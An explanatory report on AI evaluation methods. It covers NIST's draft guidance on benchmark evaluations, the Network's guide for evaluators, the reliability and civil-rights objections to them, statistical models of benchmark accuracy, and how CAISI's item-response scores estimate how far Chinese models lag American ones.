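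Evaluators should write down what they want to know before they pick a benchmark, because the objective determines which number they need. A hospital that wants help with routine notes might look at the share of notes without errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". A hospital assessing worst-case risk would look for the most dangerous error in any note, even if almost all the notes were free of errors.

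Evaluators designing a test procedure have to balance comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and getting the best performance out of each model. For example, model A might score 80 per cent with a standard prompt and 82 per cent with one written for it, while model B scores 70 and 85 per cent. A would lead by ten points with the standard prompt, but B would lead by three with tailored prompts. A company that will send the same prompt to whichever model it buys should use the first comparison, while a security agency that wants to know what skilled users could get the models to do should use the second. NIST also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary a setting to see how much the score changes.

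For reporting, NIST distinguishes variation between runs from variation due to the choice of items. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Evaluators should limit their claims to what they tested. "The model can repair 70 per cent of network faults" is too broad a claim for the invented network-repair test. A better one is that the model repaired 70 per cent of 200 simulated faults, in one attempt each and without tools, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 76 per cent. Workado made too broad a claim when it advertised a result for academic writing as if it applied to marketing copy.

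The comment period for NIST's January draft of AI 800-2 ended on 31 March 2026. The Network's guide, published in July, still linked to that draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by the start of December. An evaluator who claims to follow AI 800-2 should therefore say which version.

NIST had said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November the centre, by then called CAISSI, invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from a model's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a comment deadline of 22 February. So the centre was still publishing guidance the month ABC News reported it had stopped publishing its research.

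### The Network's guide for outside evaluators

The Network's advice overlaps heavily with NIST's. CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025 to identify best practices, and NIST reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. The Network finished its guide around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Because the guide openly builds on the draft, the overlap is not independent evidence that the advice is right. The guide mainly adds practical help for outside evaluators who use tests that other people wrote.

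The Network tells these evaluators to survey the available benchmarks and examine each candidate. They should read some items by hand, record what the benchmark is said to measure, and judge how accurate that description is. They should also decide whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. They should then check whether the difficulty suits the models, whether the items are numerous and varied enough, and whether the models might have seen them. If the evaluators plan to compare models with people, the human scores must also be statistically sound.

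The client's needs can affect the choice of metric. In the Network's example of a hiring program, an employer who fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the program finds. An employer who wants to avoid interviewing weak candidates should look at precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong.

The Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the items used for the final score. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and calculate the final score from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they don't look at beforehand.

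This division removes a bias but makes the score less precise. With 200 items, an evaluator might explore on four, tune on 146 and keep 50 for the final score. If the model gets 90 per cent, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 items and 2.1 with all 200. The bias from tuning on every item might be smaller than that. If chance moves each prompt's score by about one point, and the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is. But this bias always raises the score, and it does so most for the model that the evaluator spent the most time tuning. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning items matters more than their share. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on about 50 items and keep 150, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

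Software can't mark open-ended answers by matching them against a key, so evaluators often use another language model, called a judge. The judge marks the answers against a rubric, a written description of each scoring level. The Network says evaluators should compare the judge's marks with people's marks on a representative sample. They can also use several judges and measure how often these agree, although judges that share a fault will agree on wrong marks.

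Evaluators can also use the comparison with human markers to correct the score, which is called prediction-powered inference. Say a judge passes 80 per cent of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge passes 82 and human markers pass 75, so the judge's pass rate is seven points too high and the corrected score is 73 per cent. If the judge wrongly passed nine of those 100 answers and wrongly failed two, the corrected score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The human marks alone would give 75 per cent with a standard error of 4.3 points. The judge's 1,000 marks therefore add some precision, and the method does not assume they are correct.

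The Network also warns that automatic grading may lead evaluators to favour abilities that a computer can score easily. A test of legal advice, for instance, could check whether a model cites the right statute but ignore whether a client would understand the answer. The Network recommends making the decision to automate a separate step in test design.

The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still draw a conclusion that the score doesn't support. NIST's draft does cover the limits of claims, so evaluators need both documents. The guide also leaves out how to build new tests and several kinds of evaluation, including tests of safeguards, human uplift studies and most of the special problems of testing agents. This last gap makes the guide less useful for judging frontier models, since AISI's cyber ranges and many of CAISI's tests involve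 agents, though the Network says many of the guide's practices apply to agents too.

### Applying the checks to GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a science ministry considers using this benchmark to choose which of the leading models would best help its researchers.

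| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure the ability? | It tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, but researchers rarely choose between four given answers | Partly |
| Is it hard enough? | An independent tester has retired it to a list of older tests | No |
| Does it have enough items? | 198 are too few to separate models a few points apart | No |
| Could models have seen the items? | The questions have been public since 2023 | Yes, so scores may be too high |
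| Is grading reliable? | Software can check the chosen letter, and no judge is needed | Yes, if it reads the letter correctly |
| Is it cheap, with earlier results for comparison? | It is short, and many developers have reported scores | Yes |

Guessing among the test's four options raises the score. A model that knows 80 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 85 per cent on average (80 + 20/4). This matters less for the ministry than the test's difficulty. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPQA Diamond among its "legacy evaluations", along with the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the benchmark that developers mentioned most that year.

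Evaluators can use a power analysis to calculate how many items they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between scores of 90 and 93 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 1,350 items per model if each model took different items. If both models take the same items, and one is right and the other wrong on 9 per cent of them, about 780 items are enough. GPQA Diamond has about a quarter of that number, and far fewer would remain if the ministry set most of them aside for tuning.

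The difficulty of the questions is also hard to interpret. NIST's *New Report*, an explainer on AI 800-3, estimates difficulty from the answers of 22 language models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a benchmark with a larger share of chemistry would have given lower scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, the ministry can't assume that a model that answers the "expert" questions can also answer the easier ones.

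The ministry should not use GPQA Diamond to choose between the leading models. It can still use the benchmark to check its test set-up by comparing its own score with the developer's published one, as the Network advises. Contamination has little effect on this check because both scores come from the same model and the same questions.

### The Princeton researchers' objection

Princeton University researchers praised the structure of NIST's draft but objected that it focuses on capability and treats reliability as secondary. NIST's own framework for managing AI risks makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI. The researchers drew on their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which included more than 500 benchmark runs, and divided reliability into four properties.

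| Property | Question | Way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Reword the instructions, reorder the data, make its tools fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Compare its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | Look for broken rules in transcripts and rate their severity |

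An average score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. For example, two agents might each solve 70 per cent of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30, so a company can give those 30 to people. The second has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. Over five runs, it would solve only about 17 of the tasks every time (100 × 0.7⁵), and the company can't predict which tasks it will fail.

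The researchers reported that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. The models are also at least about a year old, so the results do not show how reliable the leading agents of December 2026 are.

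Errors in an answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. Suppose an agent states 95 per cent confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 95, so its confidence matches its results. If the key is wrong for ten of the tasks it solved, its measured accuracy falls by about a tenth, from 95 to 85 per cent, while its measured overconfidence rises from zero to ten points. Removing tasks with known grading errors from the customer-service test τ-bench improved predictability scores for almost every agent.

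They asked NIST to add reliability to the objectives in the first part of the draft, require repeated runs and varied conditions in the second, and add scores for each reliability property to the reports in the third. They also wanted evaluators to report whether a person will supervise the system, since 90 per cent accuracy may be acceptable for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

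These recommendations closely follow the researchers' own method, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on that method. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. But someone buying an agent that will act without supervision also needs to know how much its results vary between runs. A universal rule of five runs would be too strict, however. An evaluator who can run 1,000 attempts will often get a more accurate average from 1,000 different tasks than from 200 tasks attempted five times.

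### The civil rights coalition's objection

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society groups objects that evaluators could follow the draft carefully and never look for discrimination. The letter describes how the Alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers. It concludes that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure.

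A simple test of a system that recommends houses might check whether every recommended house fits the buyer's budget and has enough bedrooms. A system could score 100 per cent on this test while recommending areas with good schools to 60 per cent of white buyers and 45 per cent of black buyers who made otherwise identical requests. Civil rights lawyers call this disparate treatment. Evaluators can detect it by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race.

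Evaluators need a different test for disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes. For example, a system that recommends houses near the buyer's current address may treat two identical requests identically and still preserve existing segregation. Paired requests with the same address would not reveal this, so evaluators would have to compare outcomes across groups of realistic buyers.

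EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, says the priorities are to make civil rights principles an explicit part of the framework and to develop benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending. The coalition also asked NIST to count discriminatory answers as worst-case behaviour, involve legal and compliance staff, and recommend what to do when a test reveals harm.

The Alliance's housing test also supports the Network's advice on graders. Alliance staff manually checked the raw data and found made-up information and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. They also warned that a provider could withdraw the judge model, which would break the test. A replacement judge might mark more generously, so scores could rise even if the tested system hadn't changed. To prevent this, evaluators can have both judges mark the same answers before switching.

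The National Fair Housing Alliance and its partners are right that the draft leaves a serious gap. Baack and colleagues found no tests for social bias in the benchmarks they examined. NIST has shown it can report results by group, as it did for face recognition in 2019. But the coalition repeatedly asks NIST to "require" checks, which voluntary guidance can't do. Separate results for each group also need many more items. If an evaluator divides 200 items equally between ten groups, a score of 90 per cent for one group has a standard error of 6.7 points. To reduce the standard error to 2.1 points for every group, the evaluator would need 2,000 items.

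When CAISI released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have published a reply. The Network took up some of the Princeton work by referring evaluators of agents to the researchers' paper on reliability. NIST's statistical report, published about six weeks before the comment deadline, also includes a way to measure consistency.

### Accuracy on a fixed set and on a wider class

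*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the items of that kind the test could have included.

Whether an evaluator needs benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy depends on the claim they want to make. If a tax office uses only 200 standard letters and tests a model on all of them, benchmark accuracy is enough. If the model must also answer new letters, and the 200 are only examples, the office needs generalised accuracy. The best estimates of the two are usually close, but their uncertainty can be very different.

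Let *p* be the model's chance of solving a particular item. *B* is the variance of *p* between items, which measures how much easier some items are than others. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much the results on a single item vary between runs. With *n* items and *R* runs of each, the standard errors are:

- √(*W* / (*nR*)) for benchmark accuracy
- √((*B* + *W*/*R*) / *n*) for generalised accuracy

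More runs reduce only the terms that contain *W*. The table applies these formulas to three models that all score 90 per cent on 200 items. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| How the model reaches 90% | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalised accuracy, 1 run | Generalised accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 180 items, never solves 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
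| Always solves 160, solves 40 half of the time | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Has a 90% chance on every item | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The first model's answers never change, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90 per cent. But its generalised accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 86 to 94 per cent. More runs on the same items would not narrow this interval. The evaluator would need 800 items in total to halve the standard error.

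Even for the second model, which is probably closer to how real models behave, no number of runs can reduce the uncertainty below 1.4 points. Repetition could eventually remove the uncertainty only for the third model, because all its items are equally hard.

Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √*n*, as AISI did in its Trends Report. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For example, with one run, the method gives about 2.1 points in every row of the table, even though the first model's benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty.

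NIST notes that some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose two models score 90 and 87 per cent after ten runs, each has the pattern in the second row, and the items they tend to get wrong are unrelated. Their benchmark accuracies differ by three points with a standard error of 0.7, so the first is clearly better on this test. For generalised accuracy, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so the three-point lead could be due to the choice of items.

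### Generalised linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple model of this type is

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that AI model *i* solves item *j*, *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The method is called linear because it subtracts difficulty from ability, and generalised because it does so on the log-odds scale, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. It is called mixed because it treats abilities as fixed numbers and difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

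A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty (*d* = 0). Its chance falls to 77 per cent on an item one unit harder and rises only to 96 per cent on an item one unit easier. To estimate generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages these chances over the whole bell curve of item difficulties. If σ is 1, the average is about 87 per cent, which is below 90 because harder items lower the model's chance more than easier items raise it.

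Treating the items as random draws lets the evaluator generalise to items that nobody has written yet. Military testers apply the same idea to days of testing. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that a simple mixed model can account for day-to-day differences in a system's performance and still support conclusions beyond the few days tested. Item response theory uses closely related equations, which also help evaluators combine several benchmarks.

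Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading models to GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). When its assumptions fitted the data, the method gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to ordinary averages, but often with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from the assumptions, so the narrow interval may be wrong if difficulties don't follow a bell curve, for example because half of the items are trivial and half are almost impossible. Evaluators can partly check for this by comparing the fitted statistical model with the data.

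The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the penguin questions, but their performance varied more from one question to another. The reverse was true of the fallacy questions. An evaluator with money for further testing should therefore write more penguin questions, but would gain more from repeated runs on the fallacy questions. An evaluator who already runs each item several times can also get one of the reliability measures that the Princeton researchers wanted from the same figures, at no extra cost.

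### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval for generalised accuracy assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the wider class of questions. Benchmark designers rarely draw such a sample. They write the questions they can think of and keep those that seem good or hard enough. An interval for GPQA Diamond therefore applies to questions that similar people would write and select in the same way, but may not apply to the questions that scientists ask in their work.

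The interval also usually comes from one prompt and one set of tools. NIST's draft warns that variations in prompt format or the test environment can change results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't cover. Suppose scores on the 200-item test vary across reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of three points. For someone who will use a different prompt, the standard error is then √(2.1² + 3²), or 3.7 points, and the interval around 90 per cent widens from 86 to 94 per cent to about 83 to 97 per cent. Evaluators can estimate this variation by testing several prompts and adding a random effect for the prompt to the equation.

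Adding items or using a better equation does not remove a bias that affects the whole test. In the invented network-repair benchmark, leaked solutions raised a model's score from 70 to 76 per cent. If the benchmark had 20,000 items and the same share had leaked, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 75.4 to 76.6 per cent, which is narrow but far from the model's true score of 70 per cent.

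## How the US combines many benchmarks into one capability score

Officials often want one figure for a model's abilities in several fields. In May 2026 CAISI, the American test centre, began publishing such a figure, which combines results from about 15 benchmarks. CAISI uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models are behind American ones.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to GovConExec. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the American lead was clearest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

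In December CAISI published a table of eight benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI had no combined score, so it summarised the table in words, calling the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 13.8 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on one cyber benchmark and no higher on the other, so another reader could have described the same table quite differently.

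CAISI (2026) introduced the combined score in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek V4 for short), which put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and six days later it published a joint test with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's list of CAISI's publications runs to the end of 2026, and the last model assessment on it covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates that assessment to 17 September and reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

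### The item response model

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It assumes that AI model *i* solves item *j* with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θᵢ is the AI model's ability and δⱼ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. This is the Bradley–Terry model behind Chatbot Arena, with an item replacing one of the competitors.

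The computer estimates the items' difficulties and the models' abilities together by searching for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. An item that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such items gets a high ability.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 800 therefore means nothing by itself, and it may not mean the same in two reports unless CAISI fixes the scale in the same way for both.

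CAISI reports abilities in points, like chess Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving an item, so one unit of θ is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving an item are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

Suppose GPT-5.5 has an 80 per cent chance of solving an item. Its odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The 460-point gap divides those odds by 14.1, so DeepSeek V4's odds are 0.28 and its chance of success is 0.28/1.28, or 22 per cent. The same gap produces a much smaller difference in the chance of success on very easy or very hard items.

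| GPT-5.5's chance | GPT-5.5's odds | DeepSeek V4's odds | DeepSeek V4's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The fourteenfold difference in odds applies to a single item, and the difference across a whole benchmark is usually smaller. If half of a test's items were like those in the 80 per cent row and GPT-5.5 solved the other half 99.9 per cent of the time, the two models would score about 90 and 60 per cent overall. The odds computed from those scores differ only about sixfold.

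Each of the two scores has a 95 per cent margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, and the true ratio of the odds probably lies between 11 and 18.

### Why CAISI doesn't take a plain average

The main advantage of item response theory is that it can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. CAISI's data include 35 models, some of them old, and few can have been tested on every benchmark.

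In the May evaluation, for example, technical problems left OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini without a score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI had averaged each model's available domain scores, GPT-5.4 mini would have beaten DeepSeek V4 by 65.3 per cent to 63.1, because only DeepSeek V4's average would have included the hard test. On the four domains that both models completed, DeepSeek V4 leads by 67.3 per cent to 65.3. The item response scores also put DeepSeek V4 ahead, by 800 to 749, because the method takes the difficulty of each item into account.

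Combining benchmarks with this type of statistical model still requires choosing weights. In May CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. When two AI models attempt the same items, the statistical model always gives the higher ability to the one with the higher weighted total. The weights therefore affect the ranking as much as they would in an ordinary average.

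### How points become months

To estimate how many months a Chinese model lags behind American ones, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, which are those that beat every earlier model from the same country. It then finds when American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

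If the American line is *S*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, a model that came out at time *t*₀ with score *S* is behind by *t*₀ − (*S* − *a*)/*b* months. Suppose the line is at 1,200 points when a Chinese model with 800 points comes out. The Chinese model is eight months behind if American models gain 50 points a month (400/50), and ten months behind if they gain 40. A 28-point error in the Chinese model's score would change the estimate by only about half a month, so the slope matters more.

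A straight line also hides uneven progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, roughly 200 points more than GPT-5 six months earlier. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6. CAISI does not make clear whether it measures the lag from the fitted line or from the nearest American model, and after a jump like this the two methods can give results that differ by months.

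The lag does not predict when Chinese developers will catch up, though people can easily mistake it for a forecast. In the example, the Chinese developers are "eight months behind" and need 400 more points to reach the current American level. If they gain 40 points a month, that will take ten months, and American models will have improved by then.

Release dates are a further problem because developers choose them. CAISI's May chart covers only publicly released models, so it would have excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. CAISI's July results include it. Measuring what companies in each country can build requires a different frontier from measuring what customers can buy.

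### Where DeepSeek's gap comes from

The table gives three models' scores from the May evaluation, in order of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
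| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

The models' scores are far apart on only three of the nine benchmarks. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate these models. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a three-point lead amounts to about one problem.

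The average lead is 39 points in cyber, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in science and 2 in mathematics. The average across the five domains is 20 points. Cyber and abstract reasoning, which have one benchmark each, account for 72 per cent of that average. These figures are a rough guide to the combined score, because CAISI also used older benchmarks that are not in the table.

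Other reasonable weights produce other gaps from the same results.

| Weights | GPT-5.5's average lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Five domains equally (CAISI's rule) | 20 |
| Four domains equally, without abstract reasoning | 17 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14 |
| Mathematics and science only | 4 |

None of these is the correct one. A university that wants help with mathematics problems could treat the two models as equals, so the single score of 800 would mislead it. A company that wants an agent to rewrite its old software should expect GPT-5.5 to do much better.

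### Developers' results and the government's

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimates the lag at about eight months. CAISI and DeepSeek used different sets of benchmarks, and DeepSeek knew, or could have known, how V4 had performed when it chose its set.

CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. This rule is valuable for the same reason as preregistration, but CAISI cites no dated document that would let outsiders confirm the commitment. It was also less strict about presentation. One chart sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside some of CAISI's, which the caption describes as those on which DeepSeek V4 lags. A reader who looks only at this chart, and not at the fairer full table, sees one selection favourable to DeepSeek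 and one unfavourable.

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model 41.7 per cent on PortBench, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, much closer to the 87.1 for Opus 4.8 and 81.0 for GPT-5.5.

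An evaluator can also make a foreign model look weak by running it badly. CAISI guarded against this by using the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it ran a version that stores the model's numbers at lower precision, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics test, which also showed that the lower precision did little harm.

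This check is good at catching a badly configured model, but it covers only question-answering tests. On PortBench and the cyber tests, the model works as an agent through a scaffold that CAISI supplies. A scaffold that suited American models better could lower a Chinese model's agent scores without affecting its GPQA Diamond score. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits. Reproducing a developer's score on an agent benchmark would be a stronger check.

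CAISI limited each attempt by a weighted count of tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23 per cent, and all text it reads, including repeats, counts at another 2 per cent. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones, and it rereads its earlier work at every step, which brings its total reading to 20 million. Its weighted count is 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000, just under the limit of 1 million for PortBench and the hacking puzzles.

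Using the same limit for every model does not account for price. A cheaper model could make more attempts for the same money, and a buyer might care about results per dollar. In a separate cost comparison, CAISI used only tasks that both DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

### One ability for many skills

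CAISI's formula gives each AI model a single ability score. If Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, Opus 4.6 should be more likely to answer any given item correctly. Yet DeepSeek V4 scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks in the table (all three in mathematics and one in science). Those four differences are five points or less, and chance could explain some of them. But they all fall in DeepSeek V4's two strongest domains, which suggests that the models differ in their strengths as well as in their overall ability.

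The comparison with GPT-5 raises the same doubt. On the four benchmarks that appear in both tables, DeepSeek V4 scored higher in May than GPT-5 did in December, by about 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, 3 on GPQA Diamond, 4 on SMT 2025 and 5 on OTIS-AIME 2025. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two tables, especially for software repairs. Still, if the two models have similar combined scores, GPT-5 must have done better on other tests, and the May table doesn't show which ones because it leaves GPT-5 out. A model described as "similar to GPT-5" can therefore be better at mathematics and worse at something else.

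CAISI says it chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well, but it published no figures on the accuracy of the predictions. It could hide a tenth of the results, fit the formula to the rest and report how well the formula predicts the hidden ones. It could also compare the formula with more flexible versions. One common version gives every item a second number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Another gives each AI model several abilities, for example one for answering questions and one for working as an agent. These versions need more data, and with only 35 AI models the extra numbers might be unreliable.

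Saturated benchmarks add little information. In item response theory, an item's information about a model's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model solves the item. This is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97 per cent of the time. The mathematics domain has a fifth of the weight but can hardly distinguish the leading models.

The widest gap in the table depends on an estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the 285 hacking puzzles and used the item response model to estimate its overall score of 32 per cent. Suppose a model attempts 100 puzzles and solves 40. If the remaining 185 are harder, the formula might predict that it would solve 28 per cent of them, or 52. Its estimated score would then be 92 out of 285, or 32 per cent. This is better than reporting 40 per cent, but it assumes that puzzles that are hard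 for other models are also hard for this one. CAISI does not report how many puzzles DeepSeek V4 attempted or give a margin of error for the estimate.

### What private tests add

Two of the three benchmarks with wide gaps are held-out tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and ARC-AGI-2 has a "semi-private" set that only a few outsiders may have seen. DeepSeek V4's weaker results on them could mean that contamination raised its scores on public benchmarks. But these two tests are harder for the models than most of the public ones, so difficulty might explain the gaps instead. The third benchmark, a set of hacking puzzles from a public platform, has the widest gap, and contamination of DeepSeek's training data can't explain it.

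Private tests may also be less private for some developers than for others. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never saw the questions. It sent the questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. Neither company necessarily trained on them, but if PortBench's tasks ever leaked, American developers would probably benefit first. CAISI could reduce this risk by writing some new tasks for each assessment.

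### Changes between May and July

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. It therefore lagged by about six months, compared with eight for DeepSeek V4. This difference does not necessarily mean that China had narrowed the gap by two months.

The published scores don't support such a precise conclusion. In CAISI's July table, the scores of the two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, differ by no more than 2.1 points on each of the seven benchmarks outside cyber. DeepSeek V4 is slightly ahead on two of them, including PortBench. The clearest difference is on the hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent and DeepSeek V4 has an imputed score of 32 per cent.

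Part of the change may come from differences in the tests. Abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest domains, is missing from the July table. CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and the number of benchmarks fell from 16 to 15. CAISI did not restate the weights. If it still weighted the domains equally, each of the remaining four counted for 25 per cent instead of 20.

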